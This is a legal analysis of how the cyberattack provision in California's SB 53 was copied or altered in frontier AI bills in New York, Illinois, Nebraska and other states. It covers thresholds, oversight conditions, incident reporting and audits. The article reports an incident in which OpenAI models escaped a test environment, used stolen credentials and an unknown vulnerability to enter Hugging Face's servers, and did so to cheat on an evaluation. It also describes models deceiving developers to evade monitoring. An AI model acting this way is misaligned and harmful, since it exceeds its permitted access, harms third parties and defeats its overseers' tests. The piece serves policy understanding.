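# Cyberattack provisions in state frontier AI bills modeled on California's SB 53

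## The cyberattack clause in California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, it was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", report serious incidents to the state, and let certain employees raise safety concerns without punishment.

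SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only three kinds of behavior by a model, one of which is a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. In 2025 and 2026, legislators in other states introduced frontier AI bills. Some of these bills copied California's wording on cyberattacks exactly, while others reworded it, limited it to certain targets, extended it to attacks that people lead, or left it out. Small differences in wording can determine whether a given attack is covered.

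### Whom the law binds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or has started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

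The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing two weeks before the signing, describes a "very light-touch approach" under which developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. None of the duties described above is a safety standard in the usual sense. How much developers must explain depends on which risks count as catastrophic.

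### The clause and its elements

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to mass casualties or very large property loss in an incident where the model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is evading the control of its developer or user. The third is acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

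The first half of that last item is the cyberattack clause. With the general words of the definition around it, it has these elements:

| Element | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Actor | The frontier model itself |
| Act | "A cyberattack", with no definition |
| Target | Any |
| Autonomy condition | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Causal link | The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model will "materially contribute" to the harm |
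| Single incident | The harm arises from one incident |
| Casualty threshold | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people |
| Damage threshold | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |

The actor and the autonomy condition narrow the clause the most. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to break into a hospital network, with a gang member choosing each target and approving each step. The statute does not require human oversight to come from the developer's staff or from people with good intentions, so on a literal reading the gang's supervision puts this attack outside the clause, however many patients die. The attack could still fall under the words on evading control if the model slipped out of the developer's control, but that reading is a stretch if the model simply did as its user asked.

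The clause is narrower than the Legislature's findings at the head of the act, which mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as an example. The operative definition still covers malicious use involving weapons, even if the model only helps a human, but it covers malicious hacking only if the user leaves the model largely unsupervised.

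It is unclear how little human supervision a model must have for the clause to apply. Someone who types one instruction and comes back a week later has probably not supervised anything "meaningfully", and someone who approves every command probably has. SB 53 has no test for the cases in between, which include the ordinary way of running an AI agent (a model that takes many steps by itself with software tools). In that case, a person sets the goal, glances at a log now and then and could stop the run at any time.

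The clause is equally unclear about what act counts as a cyberattack. Murder, assault, extortion and theft are existing crimes whose elements a court can look up, but the Legislature did not tie "cyberattack" to any crime. A later section discusses what the word covers on its own. Some of the uncertainty may not matter much in practice, because the crimes listed alongside cyberattacks overlap with hacking. An autonomous ransomware campaign looks like extortion, and an autonomous raid on bank accounts looks like theft, however "cyberattack" is defined.

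The clause does not limit what the target of a cyberattack can be. A power company, a bank and a private laptop all qualify, and the definition does not require the victim to be in California.

The definition requires only that the developer's activity will *materially contribute* to the harm, a looser standard than causing it. The listed activities include storage and use as well as deployment, so a model that never leaves the company's own servers can pose a catastrophic risk. The definition also concerns risk, which exists before any attack, so a developer has to consider what its model might foreseeably do.

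The single-incident rule, by contrast, narrows the clause. If a model carries out ten unrelated attacks that cost $200 million each, no single incident reaches the threshold, even though the total is $2 billion. If one piece of self-spreading code causes the same total damage across ten companies, that looks much more like a single incident. The Legislature did not define "incident" either.

Either threshold is enough on its own, and both use "more than", so exactly 50 victims would not be enough. For the money threshold, the statute defines property as "tangible or intangible property", which should cover at least some losses of data and software. This matters because many cyberattacks cause no physical damage.

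Under section 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, loss of value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. If a company's market value falls by $5 billion on news of a breach, none of that fall counts toward the property damage threshold, though the cost of rebuilding its systems presumably does. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the equity rule among the exclusions from "catastrophic risk", but the enacted law puts it in a separate section, several pages after the definition. Anyone who compares another state's bill with the California definition alone could easily miss it.

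### Three exclusions

The definition has three exclusions. The first covers risks from information a model outputs, if that information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion mostly matters for weapons, where the danger lies in what the model tells people. It has little effect on the cyberattack clause, which covers what the model does, because an autonomous attack is still conduct even if it uses a technique found in textbooks.

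The second exclusion is for lawful activity of the federal government. A federal military or intelligence agency that lawfully used a frontier model in an offensive cyber operation would not create a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines the term. The exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments.

The third exclusion covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Developers might try to rely on it because attacks by AI agents nearly always involve other software, such as network scanners and password crackers, but it would help them only where the model's part was trivial. A model that picked the target and wrote the attack code has contributed materially on any ordinary reading.

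### What the definition triggers

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what developers must write down, publish and report. The act does not prohibit catastrophic risk itself, so a developer whose model carried out a billion-dollar attack would not have broken it by that fact alone. Other laws might well apply, and the act leaves them in place.

A large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* and comply with it. The developer chooses its own thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the framework describes them along with its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and its response to incidents. The framework also covers risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. For cyberattacks, the developer must in effect explain how it would recognize and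 respond to a model that could do enormous damage by itself. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The second document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer publishes with each new or substantially modified model. It gives basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

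Incident reporting is stricter about what qualifies. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
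- harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A cyberattack by a model would normally be reportable only under the second item, which applies the thresholds differently from the framework. For the framework, a developer asks whether an attack *could* kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. For an incident report, the catastrophic risk must have materialized. This most naturally means that harm on that scale has happened, and a damaging autonomous attack can cause far less harm than that.

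In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated testing environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's account in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and found its way onto the internet without human direction, all to cheat on an evaluation. The actor fits the clause, the act fits on almost any meaning of "cyberattack", the target does not matter, and the autonomy condition appears to be met. But the harm seems too small, since KTVU mentions no injuries and no loss near a billion dollars. The item on deceptive techniques comes closest to covering the incident, though one could argue about whether escaping a test environment deceives the developer. The San Francisco journalist Brandon Pho reported in *California's first AI safety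 law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the law did not cover the incident and that Wiener considers the gap a mistake.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself then asked for a change. The company wants the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording has no casualty or damage threshold, and it describes the Hugging Face intrusion rather well.

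The penalties are small compared with the harms in the definition. A large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty.

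SB 53 repeats the cyberattack clause in the whistleblower chapter it added to the Labor Code. That version uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model", so it also covers a frontier developer's smaller models. Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The chapter also repeats the rule on equity losses, in section 1107.2.

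### Attacks by a model and theft of a model

SB 53 also deals with cyberattacks in which the AI company is the victim. A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Whoever copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. Theft of weights is the first item in the law's list of critical safety incidents and is separate from the cyberattack clause. It has no autonomy condition, so the thief can be a human hacker, an employee or a foreign government. It also has no 50-person or billion-dollar threshold, so a theft that leads to a single injury qualifies.

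This item also requires at least one injury. If a rival state stole the weights of a leading model and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would not have to report the theft under this item. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, and this appears to be one of them. The whistleblower chapter's version is broader and also covers weight theft that leads to property damage or loss. The law addresses prevention separately, by requiring the frontier AI framework to describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights.

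### The older wording in SB 1047

Wiener had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, according to *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* in Tech Policy Press' tracker. The bill's central term was "critical harm", which had greater legal consequences than "catastrophic risk" has in SB 53. SB 1047 barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

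The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had a separate clause for cyberattacks. It covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried them out itself or gave "precise instructions" for them. Critical infrastructure meant physical or virtual assets, systems and networks so important that disabling them would have a "debilitating effect" on physical security, economic security, public health or safety in California. The bill defined an "advanced persistent threat", a type of well-resourced attacker, but did not define "cyberattack" or specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

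The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an earlier version of the clause, lists only "$500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure" as a harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. Later versions added the references to casualties and precise instructions.

SB 1047's cyber clause had no autonomy condition. A human who attacked the electricity grid by following a model's step-by-step instructions was within it. The phrase about human "oversight, intervention, or supervision" did appear in SB 1047, but in a separate clause about models that commit crimes, and there it required "limited" human involvement. In SB 53 the Legislature put cyberattacks and autonomous crimes into one clause, and the condition, now in the stronger form "no meaningful", came to govern both. (SB 53's own earlier drafts matter for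 the Michigan and Illinois bills, and come up with them.)

SB 53 is broader than the vetoed SB 1047 on targets and narrower on almost everything else. If a person used a model's precise instructions to attack a water system and did $700 million of damage, the attack would meet SB 1047's wording but not SB 53's, because a human led it and the damage is below SB 53's threshold. If a model attacked a video-game company without human supervision and did $2 billion of damage, the attack would meet SB 53's wording. SB 1047's cyber clause probably would not cover it, because the company is not critical infrastructure, though the bill's clause on autonomous crimes might. SB 1047 also counted the damage from a series of attacks together, while SB 53 requires it to come from a single incident.

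The Hugging Face intrusion would not have been a critical harm under SB 1047 either, but it might well have been reportable. That bill's list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

### New York's two definitions

New York, the other model for later bills, now uses California's clause, but its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) began with a different one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed in December 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property. The harm had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological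 or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. (The bill's first print, as the Senate published it, had "limited" in place of "no meaningful".) The definition did not mention cyberattacks, so it covered an autonomous hack only as a crime under the penal law.

Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had opened the negotiations with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), repeals the first version and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk,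 with the same cyberattack clause, thresholds and three exclusions, and a separate section on loss of equity. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York also has a way to settle the clause's meaning without new legislation. A new office in its Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act, and those rules could presumably define a cyberattack. California has no comparable rulemaking process. The California Department of Technology reviews some of the law's definitions each year, but it can only recommend changes. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the review covers the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer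 and large frontier developer, but not catastrophic risk.

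## Illinois SB 315: the California clause enacted

Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI law, after California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a frontier AI framework and have it audited begin a year later.

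### The definition, phrase by phrase

The cyberattack clause in the final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches California's word for word. The Act also keeps California's wording on foreseeable risk and material contribution, the single-incident rule, and both thresholds (more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion). The same is true of the autonomy condition, the other crimes listed with cyberattacks, the items on weapons and on evading control, and the three exclusions.

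The only variation in the definition, apart from numbering and punctuation, is that California writes the damage threshold in words and figures and Illinois in figures alone. A criminal gang that directs a model's attack on a hospital network step by step is therefore outside the clause in Illinois too. The text around the definition differs more:

| Provision | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
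|---|---|---|
| Rule that loss of equity value is not property damage | In a section of its own | Inside the section on civil penalties |
| Models covered by the whistleblower rules on catastrophic risk | All of a frontier developer's foundation models | Frontier models only |
| Legislative findings that mention AI-enabled hacking | Yes | No findings |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
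| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For whistleblower protections, California's Labor Code uses a broader version of the definition that also covers a frontier developer's smaller models. Illinois did not copy that version, so an Illinois employee worried about a smaller model would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which protects good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

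SB 315's lack of findings could matter if a court ever has to decide what a cyberattack is. A California judge could consult the reference to hacking in SB 53's opening findings. SB 315 has no such passage, but an Illinois judge could reasonably look at California's because Illinois plainly copied the clause.

The same words can also differ in meaning between states because each state's criminal law defines the listed crimes. For instance, "theft by false pretense" is a traditional term in California, while the Illinois criminal code refers to obtaining property by deception. The two probably overlap a lot.

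Some summaries of the Illinois definition are wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists "an unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, fraud, extortion, or theft", but the act does not list fraud. The firm may have been shortening "theft, including theft by false pretense", which covers obtaining property by lying but not other frauds. For example, if an unsupervised model with ordinary access to a drug trial's records falsified the safety data, and 60 patients died, that might well be fraud, but it would not be theft and probably would not be murder or a cyberattack.

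House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch's *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law* contains a different error. It lists "AI-assisted violent crimes" among the harms the law is meant to address, which suggests a person committing a crime with a model's help, but the clause covers only what a model does largely by itself.

### The bills that came before it

The bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* begins in January 2025, eight months before California enacted SB 53. SB 315 was then titled "Business-Tech", the sort of title Illinois legislators give placeholder bills. It stalled that April. In May 2026 the Senate took it up again, and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed four floor amendments. Her May 19 amendment, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, replaced the bill's entire text after the enacting clause. The House then passed the Senate's version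 without amending it.

Edly-Allen had already introduced the California clause that February in SB 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). Its cyberattack clause, thresholds and exclusions match SB 53 word for word, and a provision on federal rules still mentioned incident reporting "to the State of California". SB 3312 kept California's 15-day reporting deadline and flat $1 million maximum penalty, and did not require an audit. It also included a version of CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 planned for California, under the name ILCompute.

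SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, had a House companion, HB 4705. SB 3261 used the same cyberattack clause and thresholds. The only change in the definition's opening was "doing the following" instead of "doing any of the following", which has no effect because an "or" still joins the three items. SB 3261 went further in how it used the definition. It would have barred a large frontier developer from using or deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The cyberattack clause would therefore have helped determine which models a company could release, which it does not do in California or in SB 315.

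SB 3261 also had a broader list of critical safety incidents. Theft of a frontier model's weights would have been reportable even if nobody was hurt, as would a loss of control that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have met that description. SB 315 has California's narrower list, so Illinois has the same gap that became visible in California after the intrusion.

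The House had a further bill on the California pattern, HB 4799. The synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives it the same formal name as SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, along with frameworks for catastrophic risk, incident reports to the Attorney General, and ILCompute. It went to the House Rules Committee on February 6, 2026. (Two other Illinois bills, HB 3506 and SB 3444, follow different drafts and have sections of their own below.)

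### Faster incident reports

In Illinois, a frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The report goes to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and to the Attorney General. Illinois also adopts California's 24-hour rule for imminent dangers.

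The 72-hour deadline may be less strict for cyberattacks than it sounds. An autonomous attack normally becomes a critical safety incident only when the harm passes 50 victims or $1 billion, and the cost of a large attack can take weeks to add up. A developer might know within an hour that its model had broken into a payment network, but not form a reasonable belief that the damage exceeded $1 billion until a month later. The 72 hours would start only then.

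Illinois also copied California's requirement that large developers send the state quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York has the same requirement.

From 2029, the emergency agency must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with any recommended updates to the act. It could recommend defining "cyberattack", a term that California's yearly review of definitions does not cover. But the act gives the agency no express power to define the term by rule, whereas New York's new office may be able to do so.

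### What an auditor can test

The audit is Illinois's main addition. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

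In Illinois, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

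The act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so the act does not directly require an audit of whether the company reported incidents on time, though an auditor could examine whether it followed the incident procedures in its own framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the whole act.

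Under Section 10, an auditor can learn a good deal about cyber risk. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test, before each release, whether a model can break into a simulated corporate network without help. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test, whether it tested the version it released, and whether the people who approved the release had the results. The auditor can also compare the published summary with the unredacted results and report a deviation if the summary was materially misleading. The auditor can check the company's measures against theft of unreleased weights in the same way.

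The auditor cannot hold the company to a safety level that the company did not choose, because the act does not set one. Suppose one developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds in half of its attempts on the simulated network, and the developer releases a model without them because it succeeded in only 40 percent. A more cautious developer sets its limit at 10 percent but releases a model that succeeded in 12 percent, also without the safeguards. The auditor would have to report a material deviation at the cautious company but might find nothing wrong at the first, even though the first company's model is more capable of carrying out cyberattacks.

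A success rate on a test network also does not show whether a model could cause $1 billion of damage. To judge that, a developer has to estimate which real targets the model could reach, how fast an attack would spread and what the victims would lose. An auditor can confirm that the developer made such an estimate in the way its framework describes, but the required contents of the audit report do not include an assessment of whether the estimate is sound.

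Because the act doesn't define "cyberattack," auditors will also probably have to use the company's definition when they judge whether its framework deals with the risk of a catastrophic one. A framework might cover intrusions into computer networks but leave out floods of traffic that knock a service offline.

The act also leaves unclear whether auditors may run their own attacks. They are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Test logs surely count as materials, and access to the model arguably does too, but the act does not mention testing by the auditor. The company may also restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on its premises.

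Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. It may redact material to protect cybersecurity, public safety, national security or trade secrets, and details of a model's hacking ability could fall under any of those. The state has no automatic right to the unredacted report, although the company must keep it while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

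Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, since financial auditors may not know AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors could develop the missing expertise by 2028. They seem well suited to at least the cyber part of the job.

A developer can be penalized for failing to have the audit done or for failing to follow its own framework, but not for a bad audit report itself. The Attorney General could still use an auditor's findings as a lead on framework violations.

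### Support and the case for matching definitions

SB 315 had little opposition in the legislature. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. LegiScan lists sponsors from both parties, including the Republican leaders in the two chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Edly-Allen says the law is meant to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) presents the law as modeled on those of California and New York.

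Pritzker followed other states because Congress had not acted. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that he accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests", and describes the signing as a step toward a national framework built by the states. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks such a framework already exists in effect, because frontier model developers operate nationwide and three large states with nearly the same rules amount to a "de facto national compliance standard".

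Matching definitions let a developer use one assessment for every state. Because Illinois copied the clause exactly, the assessment a company prepares for California will also work for Illinois. If Illinois had limited the clause to attacks on critical infrastructure, or dropped the autonomy condition, the company would have had to assess its models against two lists of attacks, or against one list broad enough for both states. Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programs to need "only modest adjustments", with the audit as the significant new cost. Differences in deadlines matter less, because a company that reports within 72 hours also satisfies California's 15-day rule.

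New York and Illinois copied California's list of incidents, including its gap. Both states had enacted the list by the time the Hugging Face intrusion exposed the gap. If California now corrects its law, the other two states will have to amend theirs to keep the three laws consistent.

Developers could also face different interpretations of the same clause in different states. Each state's Attorney General enforces that state's law, and New York may define terms by rule. For example, New York could decide that knocking a website offline is a cyberattack, while an Illinois court could decide that it isn't.

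### What could displace the law

The act has a mechanism for giving way to federal rules. The emergency agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets these conditions:

- its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter;
- it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act;
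- it requires independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's.

A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated federal rule counts as complying with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets that rule, and violates the act if it fails to meet it. SB 53 has a similar mechanism, but it replaces only the section on incident reporting. The Illinois mechanism can replace the whole act, so a federal definition of a dangerous cyberattack could replace the California clause for any developer that chose to follow the federal rule.

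No federal rule seems close to qualifying. According to Latham & Watkins, the executive order President Donald Trump issued on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Because the review is voluntary, it does not require anyone to be audited. The firm expects that a later federal framework could qualify if it included audits, incident reports and risk assessments.

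Developers would have no choice about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 315 has no such provision, but the result would be the same, because a valid federal statute prevails over state law under the US Constitution. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, though the federal government can challenge the statute in court. If Congress barred states from regulating catastrophic risk from frontier models, the clause would probably become unenforceable in California, New York and Illinois.

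The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in July 2026 that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, and that Illinois's might be more exposed because of its audit requirement. If a court struck down only that requirement, the cyberattack clause would remain, because the act's provisions are severable. Illinois's law would then look much more like California's.

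## Nebraska LB 1083 and Tennessee HB 1898: the clause joined to child-safety rules

In early 2026, legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee proposed bills that combined the California clause with provisions on chatbots that harm children. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* counted at least four states with such combined bills that year: Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Tennessee's HB 1898 shares its title, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, with Illinois's SB 3261. Neither the Nebraska nor the Tennessee bill became law.

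### Nebraska's copy of the definition

Senators Tanya Storer and Carolyn Bosn introduced LB 1083, the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, on January 15, 2026. The cyberattack clause in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) is the same as California's, including the autonomy condition. The bill also has the same thresholds (more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion), single-incident rule, "materially contribute" standard and three exclusions. It does not define "cyberattack".

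LB 1083 changes one phrase in the list of crimes next to the clause. It replaces California's "theft by false pretense" with "theft by deception", Nebraska's own name for the offense. Illinois kept the California phrase, even though its criminal code also refers to deception.

California and Illinois both provide that a loss in the value of equity is not damage to property. LB 1083 omits this important rule. If a company's share price collapsed after an attack, Nebraska's Attorney General could have argued that the shares were intangible property, which the bill's definition of property covers, and that the attack had damaged them. A developer would have answered that the shareholders still owned all their shares. The bill does not settle whether a fall in price is "damage".

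LB 1083's findings mention "grave and catastrophic risks" and risks to minors but, unlike SB 53, do not mention AI-enabled hacking. The bill describes attacks on computers only where it reprints Nebraska's public-records statute to amend it. That statute lets officials withhold records on systems that protect computers "against terrorist or other attacks". It serves a different purpose and would have given a court little help interpreting the clause.

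### Incidents, whistleblowers and chatbots

Nebraska's list of critical safety incidents is broader than California's. A developer would have had 15 days to report any theft, unauthorized modification or accidental release of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's item on weights requires an injury. The developer would also have had to report a loss of control that demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

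LB 1083 is more explicit than SB 53 about catastrophic risks that have materialized. California's item refers only to harm resulting from such a risk, which leaves some room to argue about scale. Nebraska's item repeats the thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage or loss. An autonomous attack that destroyed $900 million of property would not have met the damage threshold, though the developer might still have had to report it as a loss of control.

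LB 1083's whistleblower section would have covered cyberattacks that fall outside the clause. In California, an employee's report must concern either a violation of the act or a danger from a catastrophic risk. LB 1083 would have protected an employee who reasonably believed that the company's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, whatever the source of the danger. An employee who learned that a gang was directing the company's model against hospitals could have reported it, even though the attack falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk because the gang supervises the model.

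The chatbot half of the bill covers harm on a much smaller scale, including harm to a single child. It applies to "large chatbot providers", companies with annual revenue of at least $25 million, counting affiliates, whose chatbot has at least a million monthly users and is likely to attract minors. They would have had to report any "child safety incident", in which a chatbot does something to a minor that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The maximum penalty for a chatbot provider was $50,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for a large frontier developer.

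Nebraska's bill would have required both frontier developers and chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan", its name for the frontier AI framework. Frontier developers would have described how they assess catastrophic risk, including the risk of an autonomous cyberattack, and chatbot providers how they assess risks to children. A chatbot provider that had not trained a frontier model would have had no duty to assess the risk of cyberattacks.

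### What the Attorney General could redefine

Under LB 1083, Nebraska's Attorney General would have reviewed developments in AI each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and could have updated four definitions by rule: frontier model, frontier developer, large frontier developer and large chatbot provider. No official in California has that power; the Department of Technology can only recommend such changes to the legislature.

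The four terms do not include "catastrophic risk" or "cyberattack", so the Attorney General could have changed which models the clause covered but not which attacks. If developers learned to build frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the Attorney General could have lowered the computing threshold to include them. This power would not have allowed the Attorney General to settle whether flooding a hospital's website with traffic is a cyberattack, or to lower the casualty threshold to 20.

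The bill also listed factors for the Attorney General to weigh when updating a definition, including federal and international thresholds and those "used by other states in similar laws". This would have helped keep Nebraska's definition of a frontier model close to California's, even if California later amended it.

### The hearing and the replacement text

The Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee heard LB 1083 on February 9, 2026. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*, Storer called the bill a "light approach" that would not stifle startups because it applied only to the largest developers. She also said it fit President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, which leaves room for rules that protect minors.

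Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that also backed the Tennessee bill, gave the main argument for LB 1083's approach. He said that developers need room to improve their safety practices and that most legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules. He argued that the state should therefore let companies write their own standards, require them to publish the standards, and hold them to what they published. Bebe Strnad of the Attorney General's Office agreed that technical decisions should stay with developers.

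That argument is persuasive for testing a model's hacking ability, where methods change quickly and the work requires specialists, but less so for defining "cyberattack". A legislator does not need to understand machine learning to decide whether a stolen database or an overloaded website should count.

Nobody testified against LB 1083. Its supporters included Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. The Legislature's account of the hearing is mostly about children and chatbots, with no mention of cyberattacks.

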